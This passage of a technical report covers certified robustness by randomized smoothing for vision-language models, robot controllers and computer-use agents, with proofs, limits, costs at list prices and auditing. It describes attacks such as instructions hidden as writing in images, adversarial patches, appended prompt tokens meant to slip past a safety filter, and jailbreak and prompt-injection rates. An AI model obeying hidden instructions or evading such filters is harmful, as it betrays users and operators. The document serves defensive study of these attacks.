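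The table gives these times in GPU-seconds and their cost at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The last row is an extrapolation, and the last column gives the ceiling on the radius at σ = 0.5.

| Noise samples | Time on four A100s | GPU-seconds | Cost per certificate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 s | 6.4 | $0.004 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.8 s | 11 | $0.006 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 38 s | 152 | $0.08 | 1.23 |
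| 10,000 | 380 s | 1,520 | $0.84 | 1.60 |

A user who needs a radius of only 0.5, which takes 40 unanimous answers, could certify a refusal in about the time it takes to generate one, if there is spare capacity. Seferis and colleagues point out that a commercial service may already fill its batches with queries from different users, in which case every noisy copy displaces other work.

Certifying answers to most questions about the image itself would require a denoiser. One-shot denoising with the usual ImageNet diffusion model takes about 23 milliseconds per copy on an A800, while LLaVA takes about 150 GPU-milliseconds per copy in the 1,000-sample test. Adding the denoiser would therefore raise the time for 1,000 samples from 38 seconds to about 44, and for 100 samples from 2.8 seconds to about 3.4. At 1,000 samples, the denoiser would account for only about 13% of the total time.

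That estimate is for one pass at 256 by 256 pixels, but LLaVA 1.6 accepts images up to 672 by 672. Denoising an image of that size in pieces would take nine passes per copy. The denoiser would then use more computation than the VLM, and 1,000 samples would take about 90 seconds. The denoiser's blur would also lower p_A for many questions.

Answer length also has a large effect on cost. At LLaVA's rate, certifying all 17,662 test questions in *SafeMed-R1* with 10,000 samples each would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, or $15,000. The medical model is smaller, with 4 billion parameters, but it writes out its reasoning before each answer, so it might take just as long.

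### Smoothing a safety filter instead

Delattre and colleagues avoid generating long answers by smoothing a filter that examines the request. Their filter, LLaVA-Guard, takes the image, the prompt and a written safety policy as input and outputs one word, "Safe" or "Unsafe", so the procedure can count its outputs directly. Certifying against changes to the image, with a denoiser in front of the image input, takes about 156 seconds for 10,000 samples on one H100, a newer and faster GPU than the A100. That is about 16 milliseconds per sample, a tenth of the LLaVA figure.

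On 400 memes that were hateful only when picture and caption were combined, smoothing the image lowered the filter's accuracy from 100% to 95% at σ = 0.5 and 92% at σ = 1.0. The accuracy without smoothing was 100% because the team had selected memes that the unsmoothed filter flagged. Accuracy fell less than on most of the tasks tested with denoisers, perhaps because the filter can often recognise a meme's subject without fine detail.

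The smoothed filter flags a request if the probability of "Unsafe" on a random noisy copy exceeds 0.0046%, rather than by majority vote. The certificate guarantees that this probability stays above the threshold. At σ = 1.0, this low threshold adds 3.91 to every radius compared with a majority vote, which accounts for nearly all of the average image radius of 3.99 that Delattre and colleagues report.

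The low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to get a harmful request through, but it also makes false alarms more likely. With a failure probability of 0.01, four "Unsafe" outputs among 10,000 are enough to certify that a request should be flagged. The main tests used requests that the filter ought to flag, so they don't show how many harmless ones it would block. A filter on requests also can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looks safe, though an oracle that reads the answer might.

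### Robot actions

Seferis and colleagues did not test their version for robot commands. It would suit a robot with a short list of actions, since each output is brief and the classes are clear. But a robot makes many decisions in a row, and each needs its own certificate, so at α = 0.001 the chance of at least one false certificate among 100 decisions could be nearly 10%. Certifying every decision while the robot moves would also require the whole vote to finish before each action.

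Most current VLAs output continuous movements instead of named commands. The vote fails on these as it does on text, because two noisy copies of a camera image rarely produce exactly the same joint angles, even when both movements would pick up the same cup. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng et al., 2026) certifies such models against a different attack, in which the attacker can change the pixels in one small region without limit, for example by placing a printed patch in the scene. It uses masks instead of Gaussian noise.

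The method starts with a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a given size. The robot's model runs on the image with one mask applied, then again with each second mask added. If all the resulting movements are close to the first, the robot carries out the first movement. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so this movement is provably close to one the attacker could not have influenced. With 64 masks, a single decision takes at least 65 runs of the model, and over 4,000 in the worst case.

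Lu and colleagues used tests without an attack to decide what counts as close. In the main experiments, they chose a tolerance strict enough that up to half of all unattacked episodes could fail the check. A looser tolerance would let more episodes pass but allow larger deviations. Passing the check guarantees that the robot completes its task only if we also assume that movements within the tolerance always lead to success.

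In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT performed best under patch attacks, completing 94% of its tasks, all with every decision certified. π0 completed 84% but had every decision certified in only 62%. On a real robot arm, a related model, π0.5, succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack and four of ten with a patch in view. The defence raised the number of successes under attack to six, three of which had every decision certified.

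## What a certified radius covers and what it leaves out

Most published certificates cover radii between 0.5 and 3.0, which are hard to judge without converting them into visible changes. Printed patches change an image far more than any L2 certificate allows, so defending against them requires masks.

### Radii in visible terms

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each normally stored as one of 256 brightness levels. If every value moves by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change is that amount times 388, the square root of 150,528. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of about a third of one level at every value. An ordinary image file can't store such a change because it holds only whole levels. An attacker within the same radius could instead move about 16,000 values, or 11%, by one level each, which would also be invisible to people.

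| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L2 norm |
|---|---|
| Rounding every value to a whole level | about 0.44 |
| Moving every value by one level | 1.5 |
| Turning one pixel from black to white | 1.73 |
| Turning a 2 by 2 square from black to white | 3.5 |
| Brightening the whole image by 1% of the full range | 3.9 |
| Moving every value by 8/255 | 12 |
| Moving every value by 16/255 | 24 |
| Turning a 16 by 16 square from black to white | 28 |
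| Turning a 50 by 50 square from black to white | 87 |

Turning one pixel from black to white produces a change with a norm of 1.73, the square root of 3, because a colour pixel has three values. Cohen and colleagues equate a norm of 1.0 with moving one pixel by 255 steps because they count each value as a pixel. Even a radius of 3.0, which Carlini and colleagues could certify for only 13.1% of ImageNet images, does not cover turning a four-pixel dot from black to white.

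These certificates still rule out real attacks, since changes of norm 0.5 can defeat most undefended classifiers. The radius is also only a lower bound on robustness. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that answers B in a narrow band around the image and A everywhere else. If just under half of the noisy copies fall in the band, A has a bare majority and the certified radius is close to zero. But moving the image puts even fewer copies in the band, so A remains the majority answer at every distance.

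The certificate relies only on vote shares, so it can't cover any kind of change beyond the radius. For example, an image with a radius of 3.0 has no certificate against a uniform brightening of 1%, even though that change seems harmless. Certifying larger changes requires a different kind of randomness or some knowledge of the network.

### Whether resolution weakens the guarantee

When a change is spread evenly over an image, a fixed radius allows a smaller change to each pixel value as the image grows. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 levels per value on a 32 by 32 image, 0.33 levels at 224 by 224, and 0.07 levels at 1,024 by 1,024.

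Cohen and colleagues reply that large images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. In their proof, they take any smoothed classifier for small images, with noise level σ, and build one for images with twice as many pixels per side. The new classifier adds noise at 2σ, averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels, and passes the result to the original base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the base classifier still receives noise at σ. The vote shares stay the same while the noise level doubles, so the radius doubles.

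The number of values has quadrupled, so the doubled radius covers the same change per value as before. This answers the objection for images whose extra pixels add no information. But the new classifier doesn't use any detail too fine to appear in the small image, so this construction won't work for a system that has to read small print.

Shrinking an image before adding noise has a similar effect. Averaging 2 by 2 blocks at least halves the L2 norm of any change, so a radius of 0.5 on the shrunken image covers at least 1.0 on the original.

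The curse-of-dimensionality theorems mainly concern norms other than L2, especially L∞, which measures the largest change at any single value. The attacks on LLaVA were limited to 16/255 in this norm. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that dividing an L2 radius by √d, where d is the number of values, gives an L∞ radius. Covering changes of 8/255 at every value of a 224 by 224 image therefore takes an L2 radius of 12.2. With 10,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be 3.8, nearly four times the full brightness range.

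Other kinds of noise don't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study the family of Lp norms, which put more weight on the largest single changes as p rises from 2 towards infinity. For a broad class of noise that treats all values alike, they prove that the largest certifiable radius shrinks with dimension in proportion to

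1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

for p above 2, and that Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of the best possible. For L∞ the exponent is one half. It would be zero at p = 2, so the formula gives no decline for L2. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit on L∞ for every smoothing method that uses only the top-class probability.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that gives L∞ robustness for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows with √d on 99% of the values. They conclude that, as d grows, the noise will eventually overwhelm the image and leave a trivial classifier.

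The growth in noise is proven, but it does not make the classifier trivial for every image. In Cohen and colleagues' construction, too, the noise is proportional to √d. It may obscure each pixel, but averaging across pixels removes enough of it for the classifier to work as well as before. The classifier becomes trivial only if the extra pixels carry separate information that it needs, as on a page of small print.

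### Smoothing two halves of an image

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that L2 certificates also weaken with dimension, at a rate of 1/√d. The argument relies on an upper limit on the certified radius, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any resolution. The paper's graph shows a decline because it sets σ to 1/√d, which reduces the noise as the image grows.

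Their method is still of interest as a way to use redundant pixels. (Sun and colleagues' dual randomized smoothing, which chooses a noise level for each image, is a different method.) It splits each 2 by 2 block along its diagonals to make two half-images. Each half gets its own noise and its own classifier, and the system adds the two sets of vote shares. If the leading answer has shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

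R = σ/√2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With equal shares, this radius is √2 times the ordinary one at the same noise level, because an attacker has to spread the change over both halves. But the shares will usually be lower, since each classifier receives only half the pixels. If neighbouring pixels were exact copies, half of them at noise level σ would carry as much information as all of them at √2 × σ, so there would be no advantage over ordinary smoothing with more noise.

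In tests on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 48.4% to 52.0% for classifiers trained on noisy images, and from 54.0% to 58.4% for classifiers trained to give consistent answers. Both classifiers need fine-tuning, so this is not plug-in certification. Taking two votes also roughly doubles the number of classifier passes.

With a diffusion denoiser, the reported gain was larger, from 46.2% to 53.4%. But this version rejoins the noisy halves before denoising them, so each classifier's vote depends on both halves, which the proof does not allow. Xia, Yu and colleagues justify the step by arguing that a change designed to fool the classifier hardly affects the denoiser, but a certificate has to cover changes designed to fool both. The ordinary theorem would still apply, with radii smaller by a factor of about √2. Denoising each half separately would restore the larger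 radii but probably reduce accuracy.

### Patches and writing in the image

For attacks that change a few pixels completely, counting the changed pixels makes more sense than measuring the size of the changes. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for models with several inputs, such as a camera image and a depth image of the same road. The attacker may alter a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, video frames or pieces of sound. The system draws many random subsamples of the inputs, runs the model on each one and takes a vote.

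A subsample that contains no altered element gives the same answer as before the attack. In the worst case, all the others switch from the leading answer to the runner-up. Let q be the probability that a subsample misses every altered element. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the answer is safe if

1 − q ≤ p_A − ½

For a single input with n elements, of which the attacker alters r and the system keeps k, q is C(n − r, k) / C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. With several inputs, q is the product of the values for each input, so letting the attacker change a second input makes certification harder.

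If the system keeps 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image and the lower bound on p_A is 0.99, the certificate covers any change to about 66 pixels anywhere in the image, roughly the number in an 8 by 8 square. Covering a 50 by 50 patch would require keeping only about 13 pixels, too few for any model to recognise much. Lu and colleagues' masks are better suited to a single patch because they hide one region and leave the rest visible.

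The subsampling method suits tasks in which many elements carry the same evidence. Wang and colleagues tested it on road segmentation and on recognising emotions from video and sound, where it beat an older method designed for a single input. Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of subsampling on about 100 of the memes that are hateful only when picture and caption are combined. When they kept half the words and image patches, the safety filter labelled only 12% of subsamples "Unsafe" on average, and they could not certify any of the memes.

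That comparison is not quite fair, because they must have applied a higher threshold here than the 0.0046% they used for their own method. If no example exceeded 0.0046%, the average could not be 12%. The lower threshold would not have helped a typical example, however. When the system keeps half the elements, a single altered word appears in half of the subsamples, which is enough to cancel a 12% share.

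Writing in an image is harder to cover. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, attackers can hide instructions in a picture that the model then follows as if they were part of the prompt. A black "l" ten pixels high and one pixel wide on a white background already changes the image by 5.5 in L2 norm. A certificate based on counting changed pixels or masking a region could cover a short word, but a sentence across the picture would need a mask that hides most of it. If the writing stays legible under Gaussian noise, the model could follow the instruction on nearly every noisy copy, and the procedure would then certify the attacker's answer.

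### Altered prompts

Delattre and colleagues certify their safety filter against an attacker who changes the image and adds tokens to the end of the prompt. Their hybrid smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image and then denoises it. It also gives each token at the end of the prompt a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. A single theorem gives the lowest share of "Unsafe" outputs that any permitted combination of changes could produce.

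On 100 memes that at least one of the methods could certify, the average certificate covered 3.07 added tokens, or about two words. When the attacker could add one token, the average image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. For a joint attack with three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, the method certified 38% of examples at σ = 0.5. With five or more tokens, it certified almost nothing.

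The text guarantee depends entirely on the filter's very low threshold of 0.0046%. An added token survives the random replacement three quarters of the time, and in the worst case all of those runs are labeled "Safe". The theorem can therefore guarantee at most 25% "Unsafe" outputs, so a majority vote couldn't be certified against even one added token. If three tokens are added, all three are replaced in 0.25³, or 1.6%, of runs, which is still far above the threshold.

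A deployed filter would have trouble applying this threshold. A probability of 0.0046% means one "Unsafe" output in about 22,000 runs. If an attack lowered a request's probability to that level, 10,000 runs would produce no "Unsafe" output 63% of the time. Catching the request 99% of the time would take about 100,000 runs, or 26 minutes on one H100 at the speed measured for image smoothing. Computing the hybrid certificate takes about 500 seconds with 10,000 samples, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone, because the procedure checks several text budgets.

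Protecting the whole prompt is harder than protecting its end. If the attacker may replace any token, the average certificate covers 1.02 tokens with text smoothing alone and 0.33 with hybrid smoothing. The random replacements used in smoothing also damage the original request. At σ = 0.5, the filter's accuracy is 94% when only the end of the prompt gets noise, but 34% when the whole prompt does. Self-denoised smoothing might recover some of this accuracy. In this method, the language model itself repairs the damaged text before answering, much as a denoiser repairs a noisy image.

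Changing one word can change the right answer, and a better denoiser would not solve this deeper problem. One of the memes has the caption "Look how many people love you", and Delattre and colleagues note that replacing "love" with "hate" can change the filter's decision. Small changes to an image usually preserve its meaning, so the user normally wants the answer to stay the same. For text, a certificate against every one-word replacement would also guarantee the same answer when the word "not" is added or removed.

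### Changes of scene or meaning

Ordinary changes in lighting, viewpoint or shape alter far more pixels than any of these certificates allow. Researchers have certified some models against changes that an exact formula can describe, such as rotations and shifts. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* deals with changes that a user can describe only in words.

In one example, a CLIP-type model labels a photograph "gyoza", and the user wants to know whether a more triangular shape would change the label. The user supplies two prompts, one for a gyoza and one for a triangular gyoza, whose embeddings define a plane. The method splits the image embedding into a part within this plane and a part at right angles to it. It rotates the first part towards the triangular prompt and leaves the second part as it is. The difference between the scores of any two classes along this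 path is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where φ is the angle of the rotated part and A, B and C come from the embeddings. The label can change only where this difference is zero, so solving for those points gives the exact stretches on which it stays the same. Here the label remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa".

The calculation takes one pass through the image encoder and needs no noise or vote, so it uses very little compute compared with smoothing. But it certifies a path through the embedding space, and the embeddings of photographs of real triangular gyoza may not lie on that path. An attacker can also move the embedding off the path by adding a small pixel change.

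The paper allows for a mismatch, δ, between the path and real images, and defines it as the largest distance between the embeddings of an image and a text with the same meaning. This distance is large in CLIP-type models. For example, if a photograph and its caption have a cosine similarity of 0.3, their embeddings are 1.18 apart. The paper's condition for a stable label cannot hold once δ reaches 1, because the score difference would have to exceed its maximum, the distance between the two class embeddings. Taken literally, this definition would rule out every certificate for such a model. The experiments used chosen values of δ because measuring the real mismatch would have required more labelled data.

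The paper also compared how much of each path kept the original label with the same measure for paths fitted to sequences of actual images. With text prompts as the target, the average difference on real photographs ranged from 0 to 27 percentage points and was largest for the viewpoint of aircraft. The model itself had ordered these photographs, so even this test is not fully independent. The method is most useful for finding changes that might confuse a model, which the user can then check with real pictures.

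### Stable, correct and safe answers

Wang and colleagues call a prediction certifiably stable if no permitted change can alter it, and certifiably robust if it is also correct. A deployed system can establish only stability, because it doesn't have the correct answer to compare against. Certified accuracy covers both stability and correctness, but it is an average over a labelled test set, so it doesn't show which new predictions are correct.

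A certified answer can still be wrong. With 10,000 noisy copies per image at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues tested classified about 69% of ImageNet images correctly and about 30% incorrectly. An operator can measure how often certified answers are correct on labelled examples, but the result applies to new images only if they are similar to those examples.

A certificate can also be useful when an attacker has already altered the image. If the system certifies its answer at radius 0.5 and the attacker changed the image by less than that, the original image lies within the certified region. The smoothed model would therefore have given the same answer without the attack, so if that answer is wrong, the attack did not cause the error.

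A correct system should sometimes change its output after a small change to the input. Suppose a scanned form shows "1.5" with a decimal point one pixel in size. Erasing the point changes the image by a norm of 1.73, so a system that reads "1.5" with a certified radius of 2.0 must still read "1.5" after the point is gone. When a few pixels determine the meaning, a large certified radius guarantees mistakes on some nearby images.

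Stability alone doesn't make a model safe, because a model can comply with a harmful request as stably as it refuses one. A stable embedding doesn't determine the generated answer, and a stable "harmless" label is only as reliable as the oracle that assigns it.

### Which guarantees suit a general system

For a general-purpose system, the most direct guarantee is that a label stays the same. This suits decisions with a short, fixed list of outcomes, such as whether to blur a photograph or which department should receive a scanned letter. The operator has to fix the prompt and the labels before drawing the noise, and the system has to act on the vote.

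A stable refusal avoids part of the correctness problem, because refusing a request whose text is harmful by itself is right whatever the image shows. The value of a certified refusal depends on who chooses the image. If an agent reads a web page on which someone has slightly altered a familiar image, a certificate for the original covers the attack. But a user trying to get harmful instructions from a chatbot can upload any image, and has no reason to stay within 0.5 of one the operator has certified. The operator would then have to run the vote on every uploaded image, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vote will favour a refusal.

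Stable discrete actions are useful when some actions are riskier than others. A system could take a risky action, such as sending a payment, only if the vote certifies it at a chosen radius, and otherwise ask a person. An attacker could still cause delays by making the vote too close to certify. But if the attacker has changed the image by less than the chosen radius, any action that passes the check is the one the smoothed model would have chosen for the original image, apart from each certificate's small probability of failure.

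## Running the procedure on a frontier system

The vote uses only a model's answers, so anyone who can send images to a commercial model can run it. An auditor adds the noise and runs the denoiser on their own computer, then uploads each cleaned copy and counts the answers. Salman and colleagues did this with four commercial image classifiers in 2020. At late-2026 list prices, 10,000 short answers from one of the strongest multimodal models cost about $130, very little of it for the denoiser. It is harder to make sure that all 10,000 answers come from the same model and do not affect each other.

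### What an outside auditor needs

Commercial services process images before the model receives them. OpenAI warns developers that it may resize an image before analysis, and Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* explains that Claude models shrink any image above a size limit. This processing doesn't invalidate the certificate, because under the theorem, everything that happens after the noise is added counts as part of the base classifier. The same applies to rounding the denoised image to whole brightness levels.

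Having only query access rules out some improvements. Fine-tuning a classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy considerably in several of the studies above, but according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, fine-tuning is closed to new users, so an auditor has to use the model as it is. Seferis and colleagues suggest also protecting the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings, which is impossible through a service that accepts prompts only as text.

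The model also has to stay the same during the vote and for as long as anyone relies on the certificate. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, cautions that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch. Some older models had a date in their names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the default version as "gpt-6-astra", so an auditor cannot tell from the name whether the model has changed since the vote.

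A single model name can also refer to several models. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. If the choice of model depends only on the request, the theorem still applies, but the certificate covers the combined system of safeguards and models. An auditor certifying refusals of dangerous requests will often encounter this rerouting, because the safeguards target those requests.

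### Keeping the answers independent

The confidence bound assumes that the answers are independent, so each noisy copy needs its own request that includes nothing from earlier ones. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images in one request, but if an auditor sent hundreds of copies together, the model could compare them, and its answer about one would depend on the others.

Safeguards that follow a user from one conversation to the next cause a similar problem. OpenAI describes one that combines safety signals across conversations, and has trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as high-risk. An account that sends the same harmful request 10,000 times seems likely to be flagged. If that happened after the first few hundred requests, the remaining answers would come from a stricter system than the one a new user gets, and the vote would overstate how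 reliably the model refuses. The auditor would need an account with these safeguards switched off or held at a fixed setting.

If a safety filter blocks some noisy copies, the auditor has to count each block as an answer. Leaving out the blocked copies, or drawing replacements until the model responds, would measure the vote only on copies that pass the filter. A request that fails because of a network fault can be repeated, since the fault does not depend on the image.

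Most of these difficulties disappear with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The auditor keeps a fixed copy and controls all of its inputs.

### Why random answers are not a problem

The theorem still applies to a model that chooses its words partly at random. To see why, let h(z) be the probability that the model gives answer A to the noisy image z. For an ordinary classifier, h is always 0 or 1. For a model that samples its answers, it can be anything in between, and the top-class probability is

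p_A = average of h(image + noise)

Even when h can take any value between 0 and 1, the worst case in the proof is a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, so the guarantee is no weaker. The counting also works as before, because each request combines one fresh draw of noise with one fresh answer, and the answer is A with probability p_A.

The model's own randomness reduces the certified radius. Suppose a model answers A 99% of the time whatever image it receives. No attacker can affect it, yet p_A is 0.99, so the radius cannot exceed 2.33σ however many samples the auditor draws. Asking the model five times about each noisy copy and taking the majority answer would raise p_A to about 0.99999, but would require five times as many model calls. With 10,000 noisy copies, the radius could then reach 3.20σ, the usual ceiling for that many samples.

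### What a certificate costs at list prices

Developers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image counts as 1,296 tokens for Anthropic's models and 1,229 under OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Astra. The estimates below allow 1,300 tokens for the image and 100 for the prompt, and assume that GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 count images in about the same way.

In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20 from December 1, and OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The table gives the price of one certificate for a 50-token answer and for an answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

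| Model | Short, 100 samples | Short, 1,000 | Short, 10,000 | Long, 100 samples | Long, 1,000 | Long, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.32 | $13.20 | $132 | $21 | $211 | $2,112 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.66 | $6.60 | $66 | $11 | $106 | $1,056 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.33 | $3.30 | $33 | $5 | $53 | $528 |

The short-answer prices are probably too low for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI lists reasoning settings for GPT-6 Astra from "low" to "max" and offers no way to turn reasoning off, and Google Cloud bills reasoning as output. If a one-word answer came with 500 tokens of reasoning, 10,000 samples at the top rate would cost $332 instead of $132.

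The denoiser adds little to the cost here, although it took 98% of the time in one of the ImageNet measurements. At $2 per GPU-hour, one-shot denoising of 10,000 copies at 256 by 256 pixels costs about $0.13. Denoising a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in pieces takes 16 passes per copy, which costs about $2 for the whole certificate. A more efficient denoiser would therefore save an auditor almost nothing, but a more accurate one could raise p_A and the radius.

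Auditors can save more by sending smaller images. A 256 by 256 image counts as 100 tokens with Claude, so uploading the denoiser's output at its original size would cut the price of 10,000 short answers from $132 to $36. The model would then have to work from a small image, and Anthropic warns of mistakes on images under 200 pixels. Certification is seldom urgent in an audit, so auditors can also save by waiting. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, which brings the $132 down to $79.

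These are retail prices, and a developer testing its own model would pay only for compute. Even so, the certificates cost far more than they do for open models. The estimate above for LLaVA was $0.84.

### What falling prices would change

Recent price changes have been too uneven to extrapolate. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and the middle one by 20%, but left the price of the strongest unchanged. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than its predecessor. The price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled on December 1, when a promotion ended. If the price of the strongest models fell by 20% at a time, it would take 21 cuts before a certificate with 10,000 samples cost what one with 100 samples costs now.

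Cheaper tokens would reduce the price of a certificate and an ordinary answer by the same proportion. A vote of 10,000 samples would still cost 10,000 times as much as one query, so a service that certified every answer would need thousands of times more computing than a competitor that certified none. Spending the savings on more samples would help little, because the maximum certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If newer models write longer reasoning, the price per answer may not fall at all.

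The price also does not affect how well a model recognises denoised images. No published test appears to measure this for a current frontier model, so an auditor could pay $132 and find the vote too divided to certify anything. The auditor could usually find this out beforehand with a 100-sample trial for about a dollar.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent that operates a computer repeatedly takes a screenshot and chooses an action. As with robot commands, each action needs its own certificate, and the failure probabilities add up.

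At α = 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach about 5% over 50 steps and 39% over 500. Keeping that chance at 0.1% for a whole 50-step task requires an α of 0.00002 per step, which takes about 1.6 times as many samples for the same maximum certifiable radius.

It's also unlikely that every step will get a certificate. If the vote is clear enough at 95% of steps, and the steps are independent, only 8% of 50-step tasks will be certified from beginning to end. If the vote is clear enough at 99% of steps, 61% will be.

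Each certificate also depends on the earlier ones. The model's input at step 2 includes a record of what it did at step 1, and the vote at step 2 holds that record fixed. Suppose an attacker slightly alters every screenshot. The first certificate guarantees that the agent still takes the same first action. If the website then responds as it would have without the attack, the agent reaches step 2 with the same record, and the second certificate applies. The same reasoning covers each later step until one has no certificate. From that step on, the agent might act differently, and the later certificates would then describe situations that never arise.

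This chain holds only if the record contains nothing that the vote doesn't determine, so the record should contain only the certified action in a standard wording. Two noisy copies may both lead to "click Submit" with different reasoning, and if the agent saves the reasoning, an attacker can influence later steps through it. The website must also respond consistently, because a price change or a slow-loading page can give the next step a different screenshot without any attack.

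An attacker can also alter earlier screenshots. Anthropic notes that each request an agent makes resends the full history, which may include all previous images. If the vote adds noise only to the newest screenshot, its certificate does not cover changes to the older ones. Adding noise to all of them gives one radius for the combined change. Changes of norm 0.5 to each of 50 screenshots have a combined norm of 3.5, which is more than most certificates cover. An agent can avoid the problem by dropping old screenshots and keeping only the text record, but it may then lose details it needs.

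The price depends on the length of the record. Suppose the record averages 50,000 tokens, each screenshot measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels (2,691 tokens), and the model writes 500 tokens per step. With Claude Fable 5.2, text stored from an earlier request costs $0.20 per million tokens, so the record adds one cent per noisy copy. With 10,000 copies, each step then costs about $515 and the 50-step task about $26,000, compared with $2.60 to run the task once. Without the discount for stored text, the task would cost about $221,000. With the discount and only 100 copies per step, it costs $258, but the radius cannot exceed 1.50σ.

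### Certifying every query

An operator who takes the full vote on every query can make the strongest claim, because each certified answer has its own guarantee, even when the image is new or comes from an attacker.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, a service that handles a million image queries a day would pay about $13,000 a day for one short answer per query, $1.3 million for 100 samples per query and $132 million for 10,000. Users would also get labels or standard responses, because votes can't be counted over free text. Certifying every query to a general assistant is therefore unrealistic at any likely price.

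### Certifying selected decisions or one component

Certifying only the decisions where a mistake would be expensive is far more practical. In the earlier example of an agent that needs a certificate before it sends a payment, 40 unanimous answers are enough for a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5. They cost about $0.53 at the top rate, or $8.45 with long reasoning. A fixed sample of 100 costs more but still allows a certificate when a few answers disagree, so the agent would have to ask a person less often.

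The operator can then claim that slight changes to the image did not cause the payment, but this claim does not cover the agent's other actions. The claim also depends on how the system decides which actions need a certificate. If the model decides from the image, an attacker can try to make a large payment look routine. A rule in ordinary software, such as requiring a vote for every payment over $1,000, prevents this.

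Certifying a separate filter costs even less. Developers already use small filter models alongside their main ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's safety documents, lists a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The developer of such a filter can also retrain it on noisy images. OpenAI's reduced rate for its small GPT-6 Luna, $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, gives a rough guide to the price. At that rate, 10,000 short answers about a picture would cost $0.83, if the model counts image tokens as the larger models do.

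A certified filter lets the operator claim that a flagged image would still be flagged after any small alteration. This is useful against people who slightly edit a known image to get it past the filter. The certificate does not cover what the main model does with images the filter lets through.

### Auditing a sample of inputs

The third possibility is to certify a sample of images offline and publish the results. With 500 images and 1,000 noisy copies each, short answers from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $6,600. If 400 of the images had correct answers with a radius of at least 0.5, certified accuracy at that radius would be 80%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

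The auditor could then claim a certificate for each of those 400 images and estimate how often other images from the same source would qualify. A new image has no guarantee, because it may belong to the other 20%, and only another vote can show whether it does. An attacker can also look for the images on which the model is least stable instead of picking them at random.

The certificates cover only the smoothed model, so they do not apply to a service that answers each query once, as commercial models normally do. An audit is still a reasonable way to compare models or denoisers. It could also show whether an update has made answers less stable, if the auditor repeats the vote on the same images.

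### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a model for safety. The vision and robustness sections of the GPT-6 Astra card contain measured success rates but no certified radii. To test image inputs, OpenAI sent the model forbidden requests that combined text and pictures and measured how often it responded safely. Results were generally better than for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

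For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals, OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks written by other models. Half came from an attacker that had not been used in training GPT-6 Astra. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates, but these account only for random variation in which attacks were sampled. It also reports a "worst-case" success rate against attackers who adapt over several turns, where success means that the model resisted all of a set number of attempts. The worst case in a smoothing proof instead covers every possible change within the radius.

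The card's figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, show why the number of attempts matters. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used a different test, with 1,810 selected attacks, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

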